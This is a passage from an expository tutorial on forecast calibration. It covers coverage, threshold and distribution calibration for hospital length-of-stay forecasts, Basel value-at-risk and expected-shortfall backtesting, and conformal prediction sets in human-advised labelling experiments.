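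Developers usually check forecasts like these for coverage calibration, which requires outcomes to fall below each quantile and inside each interval at the stated rate. Forecasts can pass that check at every level and still give the scheduler the wrong probability.

### The probability integral transform

Let F_X(t) be the predicted probability that a patient leaves within t days, where X is what the model knows about the patient. If the patient leaves after Y days, the probability integral transform (PIT) is F_X(Y), the predicted probability of a stay of at most Y days. For example, if the forecast spread probability evenly over stays of 0 to 10 days and the patient left after 3, the PIT is 0.3.

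A stay is at or below the forecast's τ-quantile exactly when its PIT is at or below τ. Coverage is therefore right at level τ if a fraction τ of patients have a PIT of at most τ. If this holds for every τ, the PITs are uniform between 0 and 1, so their histogram should be flat. A U-shaped histogram suggests the forecasts are too narrow, because too many stays fall in their tails. A hump suggests they are too wide, and a slope suggests they are generally too long or too short.

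When stays are recorded in whole days, the analyst needs to randomize the probability integral transform (PIT). For example, if the forecast gives a patient a 30% chance of leaving before day 3 and a 20% chance of leaving on day 3, and the patient leaves on day 3, the analyst draws the PIT at random between 0.3 and 0.5.

### Perfect coverage and a wrong probability

Imagine a hospital with two equally common groups of patients. All the stays in the table are spread evenly over the range shown.

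| Group | Forecast stay | Actual stay | Forecast chance of leaving within 5 days | Share who do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 10 days | 0 to 5 days | 50% | 100% |
| B | 10 to 20 days | 15 to 20 days | 0% | 0% |
| All patients | | | 25% | 50% |

In group A, the PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, because nobody stays beyond the forecast's median. In group B, they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Together they are uniform from 0 to 1, so the prediction intervals have correct coverage at every level. Yet the forecasts imply that 25% of patients will leave within five days, when 50% actually do.

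Checking the usual central intervals separately for each group would not reveal the problem. The central 90% interval for group A runs from 0.5 to 9.5 days and contains 90% of the actual stays, those between 0.5 and 5 days. Coverage is also correct for group B and for every other central interval. The error shows up only in one-sided questions, such as how many patients leave before the forecast median, which is all of them in group A and none in group B.

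With these patients and forecasts, one hospital could underestimate its costs while another overestimates them. Each books an operation if the chance that the current patient leaves within five days is high enough. If the patient stays longer, the hospital has to cancel the operation. If it doesn't book one and the patient leaves by then, a bed stands empty.

| Hospital | Cost of a cancellation | Cost of an empty bed | Books if the chance is at least | Expected average loss | Actual average loss |
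|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

The first hospital books no operations because the forecast chance of a free bed is only 50% in group A and zero in group B. It expects half of group A's beds to stand empty, but all of them do. The second hospital books operations for everyone in group A and expects to cancel half of these operations, but cancels none.

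Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, show that in general a uniform PIT does not guarantee that the average forecast probability of staying past a cutoff matches the share of patients who do, nor does a match at every cutoff guarantee a uniform PIT. This matters for work such as *X-CAL* (2021), which trains models to predict the length of intensive-care stays and mentions hospital-wide resource management as a use. Its training target, D-calibration, is equivalent to coverage calibration when either holds perfectly, so the forecasts in the example would meet it.

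### Threshold calibration

Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, propose a stricter condition for decisions with two actions and a cutoff. A forecaster is threshold-calibrated if

P(F_X(Y) ≤ τ | F_X(t) ≤ α) = τ, for every cutoff t and all τ and α between 0 and 1.

The condition after the bar selects the patients whose predicted chance of leaving within t days is at most α. A scheduler would use this rule to choose which beds not to book. Coverage has to be right among these patients, and therefore also among the remaining patients, because setting α = 1 gives coverage calibration for everyone.

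The example fails this condition at t = 5 and α = 0.25. These values select group B, where nobody leaves before the forecast median, so for τ = 0.5 the left side is 0 instead of 0.5. Sahoo and colleagues measure the failure by averaging the gap between the two sides over all τ for the selected patients, doing the same for the remaining patients, and adding the two averages. This threshold calibration error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in the example, and its largest possible value is 1.

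They also define the reliability gap as the difference between the average loss that the forecasts predict and the actual average loss. It is 0.25 for both hospitals above. Under threshold calibration, it is zero for every cutoff and every set of costs. To see why, consider the patients whose predicted chance of leaving within five days is p. Coverage is right among patients whose predicted chance is at most p, and among those whose predicted chance is at most some value slightly below p, so it is also right for the patients in between. For them, five days is the forecast's p-quantile, so a fraction p of them leave within five days. The hospital can then correctly predict how many cancellations and empty beds it will have.

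Sahoo and colleagues state that threshold calibration is necessary as well as sufficient for a zero gap, but this goes too far if the hospital's costs depend on the same cutoff as its booking rule. The argument above used coverage at only one level for each group of patients. All it needs is

P(Y ≤ t | F_X(t) = p) = p, for every cutoff t and every p,

which is the basic definition of calibration for the yes/no event "leaves within t days". Gneiting and Resin call this weaker condition "threshold calibration" and the original one "strong threshold calibration", and prove that the weaker does not imply the stronger.

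In a small example, two equally common forecasts both give a patient a 50% chance of leaving in the first two days, spread evenly over that time. The short forecast spreads the other 50% over days 2 to 4, and the long one spreads it over days 2 to 12. Both are correct except about timing within the first two days. Patients who leave in that period all leave on the first day if they have the short forecast and on the second day if they have the long one. For any cutoff in the first two days, the two forecasts give the same probability and their errors cancel. For later cutoffs, both are right. Every yes/no forecast of whether a patient will leave by a given cutoff is therefore calibrated, and a hospital that uses one cutoff for both bookings and costs predicts its losses correctly.

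But suppose the hospital moves patients to another ward if their forecast chance of leaving within three days is below 60%. It moves the patients with the long forecast, which gives them a 55% chance. The ward then expects 25% of them to leave on the first day, and none do. Threshold calibration rules this out because it requires every forecast quantile to be correct among the patients selected.

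### How recalibration works

The standard way to repair coverage applies a single correction to all forecasts. If 30% of stays fall below the stated 20% quantile, the method relabels that quantile as the 30% quantile, and it does the same at every other level. In the example with groups A and B, the correction changes nothing because coverage is already perfect.

Sahoo and colleagues instead fit separate corrections to groups of patients:

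1. Find the cutoff t and probability α with the largest threshold calibration error.
2. Stop if that error is at most a chosen tolerance ε.
3. Otherwise, split the patients into those whose chance of leaving within t days is at most α and those whose chance is higher.
4. Use isotonic regression to correct coverage within each part, then return to step 1.

In the example, the first split separates group A from group B. For τ up to 0.5, a fraction 2τ of group A's stays fall below the stated τ-quantile, so the correction doubles each cumulative probability, up to a maximum of 1. This changes a forecast of 0 to 10 days into 0 to 5. The correction for group B changes 10 to 20 days into 15 to 20, and both groups' forecasts are right after one round.

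Real data usually need more rounds, but as with the algorithm for decision calibration, the number of rounds is limited. Here it is at most a constant multiple of 1/ε². This guarantee assumes that the algorithm can measure the error exactly. With a finite sample, it covers only the patients in that sample, and experiments have to test whether the corrections work for new patients.

### Predicted losses and actual losses in the experiments

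For the hospital experiment, Sahoo and colleagues used 26,089 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Two neural networks predicted length of stay from 17 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, averaged over the first 24 hours. One network's predictions were normal distributions, while the other's were mixtures of a normal and a Laplace distribution, which can take more varied shapes. The researchers then compared three kinds of recalibration with no recalibration.

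They simulated 2,500 hospitals, each with one of 50 cutoffs and one of 50 ways of dividing a total cost of 10 between a wrong booking and a missed one. The table gives averages over these hospitals and six random splits of the data.

| Forecasts | Recalibration | Reliability gap | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 0.103 | 0.189 |
| Normal | Coverage | 0.027 | 0.170 |
| Normal | Threshold | 0.017 | 0.170 |
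| Normal | Distribution | 0.033 | 0.173 |
| Mixture | None | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Mixture | Coverage | 0.027 | 0.165 |
| Mixture | Threshold | 0.015 | 0.166 |
| Mixture | Distribution | 0.077 | 0.188 |

Threshold recalibration gave the most accurate predictions of loss with both kinds of forecast. Its advantage over coverage recalibration was about 0.01, roughly twice the standard deviation between splits. But the actual losses were practically the same under both methods, so it did not lead to better decisions. Using a more flexible forecast helped more than recalibrating, since the mixture forecasts had a lower loss before any recalibration than the normal forecasts had after it.

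The second task was to allocate aid to regions whose predicted wealth fell below a cutoff. The data were 4,191 samples from household surveys in six African countries, and the network predicted the value of people's assets from satellite images of lights at night. Threshold recalibration again produced the smallest reliability gap without making decisions worse.

The results on four standard benchmarks were similar. For mixture forecasts on the largest, a set of 45,730 protein measurements, threshold recalibration cut the gap from 0.052 to 0.029, but the actual loss fell only from 0.474 to 0.473. Decisions clearly improved only on the naval engine benchmark, where the loss fell from 0.167 to 0.145.

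This pattern is to be expected, because threshold calibration is a condition on predicted losses and does not require the forecasts to distinguish between patients. Sahoo and colleagues point out that a model that always issues the overall distribution of stays is threshold-calibrated. Suppose the two hospitals in the earlier example received that forecast for every patient, with a 50% chance of leaving within five days. Both would correctly predict an average loss of 0.5. The first hospital's loss would be the same as before. The second would book for everyone and cancel half of the operations, whereas it had no loss with the badly calibrated forecasts.

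The experiments also leave out the way a forecast can change the outcome in real scheduling. If staff discharge a patient early because someone else has booked the bed based on the forecast, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Checking the cutoffs that planners use

A hospital that uses a few fixed cutoffs can test its forecasts at each one with an ordinary reliability diagram. Henzi, Kleger and Ziegel (2020), in *Distributional (Single) Index Models*, did this for 18 Swiss intensive-care units, each with 10,041 to 36,865 patients. They forecast length of stay from information available 24 hours after admission, held out the most recent 20% of patients for testing, and compared the predicted and actual frequencies of stays longer than 1, 5, 9 and 13 days. All three forecasting methods were reliable at these cutoffs.

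The methods were not equally informative, however. Henzi and colleagues scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared errors of the yes/no forecasts at all cutoffs. Their method, which ranks patients by expected stay and estimates a distribution for each rank, had the best score in every unit. In one unit it scored 1.43 (lower is better), compared with 2.17 for a forecast that ignored the patient's characteristics.

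The cutoff's time of day can matter too. Most of the units discharged patients only during certain hours, so the chance that a patient has left should hardly change around midnight. Two of the methods reproduced this pattern, but quantile regression smoothed it away. A scheduler who needs a bed at eight in the morning could therefore get a misleading probability from a model that is accurate to the nearest day.

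Checking calibration at a few cutoffs is much easier than checking it at all of them. Resin and colleagues note that conditions of intermediate strength, such as calibration at every cutoff, require many reliability diagrams. For a single cutoff, an evaluator can also use a general measure for yes/no forecasts, such as the Cutoff Calibration Error of Rossellini and colleagues.

### When a planner needs distribution calibration

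Distribution calibration requires that, among all patients with the same predicted distribution, outcomes follow that distribution. It implies threshold calibration, because a rule such as "at most a 25% chance of leaving within five days" selects either all the patients with a given forecast or none of them. It also covers decisions that threshold calibration does not. For example, a hospital may choose between booking an operation this week, booking it next week and sending the patient elsewhere, with costs that rise sharply as a stay gets longer. If the forecasts are distribution-calibrated, the hospital can correctly predict its average loss from any rule based on them.

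The difficulty is that a model rarely issues exactly the same distribution twice, so there is usually only one outcome with which to correct each forecast. Song and colleagues deal with this by borrowing outcomes from similar forecasts. Their method, GP-Beta, replaces each cumulative probability q with

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a × ln q − b × ln(1 − q) + c.

The forecast stays the same when a = b = 1 and c = 0. Raising c shifts the distribution towards shorter stays, raising a and b above 1 narrows it, and making a and b unequal skews it. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts a, b and c from the forecast's mean and standard deviation, and gives similar corrections to similar forecasts.

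In a test on artificial data, the outcomes formed two separate bands, but a linear regression predicted a single peak between them. A single correction for coverage changed almost nothing, because coverage was already nearly right. GP-Beta recovered both peaks. On six real data sets, it usually improved the log loss, which penalises a forecast for giving low probability to what happened, but the gains varied widely. For a neural network's forecasts of energy use, the log loss fell from 18.09 to 7.10 with the single correction and to between 5.2 and 5.5 with GP-Beta. For a Gaussian-process model of diabetes progression, GP-Beta left it at 5.43.

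The method takes more computation than a single correction, and it works only if similar forecasts have similar errors. It also needs enough similar cases, which the hospital experiment lacked. Sahoo and colleagues divided each parameter of the forecast distribution into 20 ranges and corrected each combination of ranges separately. A normal distribution has two parameters, so there were 400 combinations for about 1,800 recalibration patients. The mixture has five parameters, which gives 3.2 million combinations. Most combinations had no patients, which probably explains why recalibration raised the reliability gap from 0.033 to 0.077 and the actual loss from 0.165 to 0.188. A method that pools similar forecasts, like GP-Beta, might have done better, but the experiment did not include one.

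A planner with one cutoff therefore has little reason to require distribution calibration, and many other planners do not need it either. For instance, if each extra day costs the same amount, the planner only needs the average predicted stay to be right among the patients who receive each action. If the planner has a short list of actions with known costs, decision calibration for that list is enough. Distribution calibration is worthwhile mainly when a hospital shares its forecasts with departments whose decisions it cannot list in advance, and has enough past patients with similar forecasts to correct the ones it shares.

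## Bank trading losses: coverage of a single quantile

Bank supervisors test a single quantile of a bank's predicted distribution of daily trading losses, rather than the whole distribution. They count the days in a year on which the actual loss exceeded the quantile predicted for that day.

That quantile is the value-at-risk (VaR). If L is the next day's loss on the bank's trading positions, the 99% VaR is the amount v for which

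P(L > v) = 0.01.

A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than $10 million on one day in a hundred. Supervisors call such a day an exception, and they backtest a model by comparing its past VaR figures with actual results. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model averages about 2.5 exceptions a year. A VaR model needs coverage calibration at a single level, whereas the hospital forecasts needed it at every level.

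### The rule

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* belongs to a set of international standards that bank supervisors agree on and countries then write into law. It lets a bank use its own model to calculate its capital for trading losses, meaning the funds it must have available to absorb them, as long as the model passes a backtest. The supervisor multiplies the model's figure by a factor that depends on the number of exceptions in the last 250 trading days:

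| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that the increases should restore the capital that a model with 99% coverage would have produced. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations and the 98% quantile is 2.05, so the model's figure has to rise by about 13%, which takes the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. Ten exceptions suggest 96% coverage, and the same calculation gives an increase of 33%, from 1.50 to 2.00. If extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies, these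 increases may be too small.

Banks count exceptions twice, once using the actual profit or loss and once using the result they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions. The higher count applies. A day with no VaR figure or no result counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. The test uses one-day losses even though the capital covers longer periods, because a large bank's positions change too much over several days for a fair comparison.

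Each trading desk has its own limits. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level within 12 months, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with a standard formula instead. An accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions at the 99% level and 6.25 at the 97.5% level over the same period.

The backtest dates from 1996, but the current version is not yet in force everywhere. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) reports that Canada and Japan already apply the new standards. The EU will follow in January 2027, with temporary relief until the end of 2029, and the UK expects to apply the internal-model rules from 2028. US regulators proposed their version in March 2026 without a clear starting date. Banks are allowed to use the standard formula for everything, and many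 seem likely to. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the EU's relief has done little to encourage the use of internal models. *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect further reform to increase their use only slightly.

### How often the test is wrong

Suppose each day has the same probability p of an exception, independently of the other days. The chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is then

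P(k) = (250 choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k).

An accurate model has p = 0.01. Its chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions in a year are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, a total of 89.2%. In the other 10.8% of years it has five or more, and the bank's multiplier rises through bad luck alone. The next table uses the Basel Committee's figures to extend the calculation to inaccurate models.

| True coverage | Green | Amber | Red |
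|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage has, on average, twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays in the green zone in 43.9% of years. Such errors matter for capital because, with normally distributed losses, this model's VaR is about 12% too low. At 97% coverage, VaR is about 19% too low, since the 97% quantile is 1.88 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.33 for the 99% quantile.

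Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If supervisors rejected models at seven exceptions instead of five, they would reject only 1.4% of accurate models but accept 37.5% of those with 97% coverage. The Committee therefore uses three zones. A red result is almost conclusive evidence that a model is inaccurate, because an accurate model produces one in about 3 years out of 10,000. A green result is much weaker evidence that a model is accurate. In its guidance, the Committee calls the chance of wrongly accepting a model in the green zone small, which is fair for a model with 96% coverage but not for one with 98%.

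The test is weak because it depends on so few exceptions. An accurate model averages 2.5 a year with a standard deviation of 1.6, and a model with 98% coverage averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2.2, so their usual ranges overlap. A supervisor would need roughly 1,200 trading days of data to catch the second model nine times out of ten while rejecting an accurate one only one time in twenty. That is almost five years, and the bank may have replaced both its positions and its model by then. With an accurate model, it would take 80 years to collect the 200 events that Van Calster and colleagues cite as a minimum for drawing a calibration curve.

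A better formula for the same count does not solve this. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed what became a standard test. For N exceptions in T days, it compares the observed rate p̂ = N/T with the stated rate p:

2 × ln[((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))^(T − N) × (p̂/p)^N].

Kupiec's test statistic is zero when the observed and expected rates of losses beyond the model's estimate are equal, and it grows as they move apart. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) reports that the test detects a model with 97% coverage about 65% of the time with one year of data and about 90% with two.

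Supervisors can learn more from one year of data by also looking at less extreme losses. In a simulation, Campbell sorted days into the worst 1% according to the model, the next 4%, the next 5% and the rest, and compared all four counts with their expected values. When VaR was 10% too low, this test detected the error in 35.9% of simulated years, compared with 19.4% for Kupiec's. When VaR was 25% too low, the figures were 94.2% and 79.7%. Gordy and McNeil (2017), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, generalise the idea by letting the tester choose how much weight each probability level gets. But a model can fail these tests because of errors in moderate losses, even if it is right about the extreme losses that threaten the bank.

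### Exceptions that cluster

The binomial calculation assumes the same chance of an exception every day, but markets have calm and turbulent periods. A bank could have a VaR that never changes. On nine days out of ten, the market is calm and no loss exceeds the VaR. On the other days, the market is turbulent and the chance of an exception is 10%. The average chance is 1%, so coverage is exactly right. In a year with 25 turbulent days, this bank stays in the green zone with probability 90.2%, slightly more often than a bank with an accurate model.

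On turbulent days, however, losses exceed the bank's 99% VaR 10% of the time, so it is in effect a 90% VaR. If losses are normally distributed, it equals 1.28 standard deviations of losses on those days. A true 99% VaR would be 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.8 times as large. If turbulent days cluster, the bank faces a run of losses above its VaR just when it is least able to raise new funds.

Peter Christoffersen proposed a stricter condition in 1998, now known as correct conditional coverage:

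P(L_t > v_t | everything known before day t) = 0.01, for every day t.

Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, call this "conditional calibration" and the ordinary 1% average "calibration on average". Conditional calibration is the counterpart of individual calibration for a single quantile, with the information available the evening before as the input. It also justifies the binomial formula, because when it holds, exceptions are independent and their number is binomial, whatever the shape of the loss distribution.

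Nobody can test the condition for every possible piece of information, so a tester has to choose what to look for. Christoffersen's test checks whether an exception is more likely on the day after another exception, by comparing the exception rate on those days with the rate on other days. If the rate is 1% after ordinary days and 20% after exceptions, the model is reacting too slowly to a change in the market. Because the test uses only the previous day, it can miss exceptions that tend to recur a week later. A later test by Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier uses the number of days between exceptions instead. In one setting, it detected a faulty model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the earlier test.

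Clustered exceptions are even harder to detect than a wrong average exception rate, because only the few days after an exception are informative. Campbell describes a 95% VaR whose exception rate is 20% on the day after an exception and 4.2% on other days. With one year of data, Christoffersen's test detects this large difference 56% of the time. A 99% VaR has about a fifth as many exceptions, which leaves the test even less data. But an accurate 99% VaR has exceptions on two consecutive days in only about 2.5% of years, so even one such pair is a reason to investigate.

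The Basel multipliers depend only on the total number of exceptions. Campbell points out that a bank with four exceptions in a row faces no penalty, while a bank with eight spread evenly over the year does, even though the first bank may have the worse model and be in more danger.

### The size of the losses

A day when the loss exceeds the VaR counts as one exception, whether the loss is slightly above the VaR or twenty times as large. Suppose two banks' models both correctly report a 99% VaR of $10 million. On the worst 1% of days, the first bank loses $12 million a day and the second loses $200 million. Both banks average 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

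VaR can also make diversification look risky. Take two independent investments that each lose $100 with probability 0.8% and otherwise lose nothing. Each has a 99% VaR of zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one loses money is 1.6%, so the VaR of the pair is $100. A bank could therefore reduce its total reported risk by splitting the pair between two desks and adding up their VaRs.

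Expected shortfall (ES) avoids both problems. It is the average of all the VaRs beyond a given level α:

ES_α = (1/(1 − α)) × the integral of VaR_u from u = α to u = 1.

For continuous losses, the 97.5% ES is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. It is (1 × 12 + 1.5 × 9) ÷ 2.5 = $10.2 million for the first bank and $85.4 million for the second. For the two investments, the 99% ES is $80 each and about $101 for the pair, less than the $160 sum. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2015) concludes that ES is a good measure for these reasons, although it is difficult to test.

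The current Basel standards base capital on the 97.5% ES. For normally distributed losses this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR, so the change from VaR matters mainly for banks whose losses have fatter tails. The Federal Reserve (2026) proposes replacing VaR with ES in the US, saying that ES accounts better for tail risk. But the mandatory backtest still counts VaR exceptions, a mismatch that Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016) point out in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*. A model with a correct 99% quantile can therefore pass the test and still produce far too little capital if it underestimates the losses beyond that quantile.

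### The dispute over testing expected shortfall

Counting exceptions has the practical advantage of requiring no assumption about how large losses can be. A test of whether the losses beyond the VaR were larger than the model implied generally requires knowing how much they vary by chance, which is hard to estimate from the few that occur each year. One established test takes the days when the loss exceeded the VaR, subtracts the predicted ES from each loss, and divides by the predicted volatility. If the model is right, the results should average about zero. At the 97.5% level there are only about six such days a year, so one huge loss can dominate the average.

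A theoretical objection to ES seemed more serious. A risk measure is elicitable if there is a scoring rule, a penalty based on the forecast and the actual loss, whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is correct. VaR is elicitable. For the 99% VaR, one such rule sets a penalty of 0.99 for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.01 for every dollar by which it falls short. In 2011, Tilmann Gneiting showed that no such rule exists for ES and suggested that this called the use of ES into question.

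An example shows why the rule can't exist. Suppose some days bring a certain loss of 10, while others bring a loss of 20 with probability 1.25% and otherwise no loss. The 97.5% ES is 10 on both kinds of day. If a scoring rule worked for ES, a forecast of 10 would have the lowest expected penalty on each kind of day, and therefore also when a coin toss decides which kind comes next. But before the toss, the worst 2.5% of outcomes consist of a 0.625% chance of losing 20 and a 1.875% chance of losing 10, so the ES is 12.5. The rule would then have to give 12.5 a lower expected penalty than 10, which contradicts the previous result.

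Forecasting the VaR as well removes the contradiction. The 97.5% VaR is 10 on the first kind of day and 0 on the second, so no single pair of forecasts is right for both. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) gives scoring rules for the pair whose expected value is lowest only when both numbers are correct. Emmer and colleagues give a simpler explanation of why this is possible. Once the VaR is fixed, ES is the average of the losses beyond it, and squared error is a suitable scoring rule for an average.

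The objection also concerns a different task from the Basel backtest. Elicitability allows a tester to rank competing models, but it isn't needed to check one model's forecasts against later losses. Kratz and colleagues describe an emerging consensus on this point. They propose to test ES indirectly by counting exceptions at several VaR levels. The average of the VaRs at 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375% approximates the ES. For a normal distribution, this average is about 6% too low because it leaves out the most extreme losses. In their simulations, tests with at least four levels detected faulty models much better than the usual count at one level.

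Ranking models still matters, because a crude model can pass every test of coverage. In a simulation by Fissler and colleagues, the expected result changes at random from day to day. One model uses each day's expected result, and the other uses only the long-run distribution. The second model passes ordinary backtests because its average coverage is correct and its exceptions don't cluster. But its VaR is always 3.29, while the first model's averages 2.33, so it requires 41% more capital on average. Its VaR is also too low on bad days. When the expected loss is 2, the chance of an exception is about 10%.

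Fissler and colleagues recommend scoring a bank's model against the regulator's standard method on the same days. When the bank used the informed model and the regulator used the crude one, this comparison clearly favoured the bank's model in about 87% of simulated years. They also suggest that supervisors could put the burden of proof on the bank, just as drug regulators require a company to show that a new medicine works better than an existing one.

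### Why coverage suits a buffer but not a choice of trades

Coverage of one quantile matches the decision about how much capital to hold. Suppose each dollar of capital costs k per day, and each dollar of loss beyond the capital costs s. One more dollar is worth holding if the chance of needing it, multiplied by s, exceeds k. The best amount v is therefore where

P(L > v) = k/s,

which is the cost-loss threshold from the rain example applied to one dollar at a time. A 99% quantile is right when an uncovered dollar of loss costs 100 times as much as a dollar of capital. (Actual capital requirements are much larger than a one-day VaR, since losses would otherwise exhaust the capital two or three times a year.)

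If average coverage is correct, the bank cannot lower its expected cost by raising or lowering its capital by the same amount every day. It might still lower it by holding less capital on calm days and more on turbulent ones, so conditional coverage matters too. If the harm per dollar rises with the size of the uncovered loss, as it may when one bank's failure damages others, the quantile alone is not enough to choose the right amount of capital.

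As Nolde and Ziegel note, supervisors do not object when a bank overestimates its VaR and holds more capital than it needs, so the Basel test penalises too many exceptions but not too few.

A trader choosing between positions has to worry about overestimates too, and needs forecasts that are right for each position. Imagine two desks that each earn $100 a day on average and have the same normal distribution of losses, with a true 99% VaR of $1,000. The model reports $1,300 for the first desk and $895 for the second. Losses exceed these figures on about 0.1% and 1.9% of days, so coverage is right on average across the desks. A bank that ranks desks by profit per dollar of VaR will move money to the second desk, although the two are identical. As it does so, more of its business will have an underestimated VaR, and its average coverage will get worse. The Basel limit of 12 exceptions would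 rarely reveal the problem, because even a desk with only 98% coverage exceeds it in about one year in 500.

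## Prediction sets for people who make the final decision

A fixed formula sets a bank's capital from its VaR, but when a model advises a doctor, the doctor decides what to do and may know things about the patient that the model does not. Many researchers propose giving the doctor a prediction set, a short list of diagnoses that contains the right one at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. Meeting this rate is coverage calibration at a single level, as in a VaR test, but for a list of labels instead of a range of losses.

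### How split conformal prediction builds a set

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from 1999 onwards, produces prediction sets with the right average coverage from any classifier, even one whose probabilities are badly calibrated. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual version, split conformal prediction, which needs n labelled cases that the model did not train on and an allowed miss rate, α.

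1. Give each held-out case a score that is high when the model thought the true label unlikely. A simple choice is 1 minus the model's probability for the true label.
2. Sort the scores. The cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way, and include those at or below the cutoff.

Suppose a clinic wants 80% coverage, so α = 0.2, and has nine held-out skin lesions with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90. The cutoff is the eighth-smallest score, 0.75, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. Each set therefore includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives a new lesion 50% for mole, 30% for melanoma and 20% for keratosis, the set is {mole, melanoma}. If it gives 90% for mole, the set is {mole}.

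Coverage is 80% if the ten lesions are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. When the score of the new lesion's true diagnosis is ranked with the other nine, it is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions, ignoring ties. The set contains the true diagnosis if this score is among the lowest eight, which has a probability of 8/10. This argument holds for any model, though a worse model produces larger sets. It no longer holds if the clinic buys a different camera or starts to see different patients.

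The 80% is also an average over all the held-out samples the clinic might have drawn. With nine lesions, about one sample in five gives a cutoff with coverage below 70%. With 1,000 lesions and a 90% target, the standard deviation of the coverage is only about one percentage point. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the average guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on samples that are too small, because it holds for a sample of any size.

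### Average coverage and hard cases

Average coverage can hide large differences between groups of patients. If a model's sets contain the right diagnosis for all of the easiest 80% of patients but only half of the hardest 20%, average coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

Doctors are unlikely to consult the model about a random sample of patients. Suppose they see 1,000 patients and consult it about all 200 hard cases and a tenth of the 800 easy ones. The sets then contain the right diagnosis for 100 + 80 = 180 of 280 patients, or 64%. If they consult it only about hard cases, coverage is 50%. A doctor who believes the 90% figure will be too quick to rule out a diagnosis outside the set.

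Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. This is a mistake because the stated rate is an average across patients and does not apply to a particular patient's set. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input. But the clinic can choose its held-out lesions from those that doctors found hard enough to consult the model about, so that the average is over the kind of patients for whom the model is used. It can also calculate separate cutoffs for several named groups if it has enough held-out cases in each.

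Both remedies give hard cases larger sets. Whether larger sets help the people who read them is a matter for experiments.

### Experiments with people

For *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people online to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw the model's top guess with its probability, its top ten guesses with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a 95% target and no probabilities. Twelve of the 16 photographs had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost. The model's held-out images did not include such distortions, so the conformal guarantee did not apply to those 12 photographs.

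Overall accuracy was 41% with no help, 63% with the top guess, 64% with the top ten and 66% with sets. The small differences between the three kinds of help conceal larger ones that go in opposite directions. On corrupted images that the model still found easy, people were right 90% of the time with the top guess, 86% with the top ten and 80% with sets, although all three displays always contained the right label. On corrupted images that the model found hard, the results were as follows:

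| Average size of set | No help | Top guess | Top ten | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

People did better with sets than with the other displays here, probably because the sets contained the right label for 90% of these images, while the top ten contained it for 60% in the first row and 20% in the second. But in the second row, people with sets did no better than people with no help, and people with the other two displays did worse.

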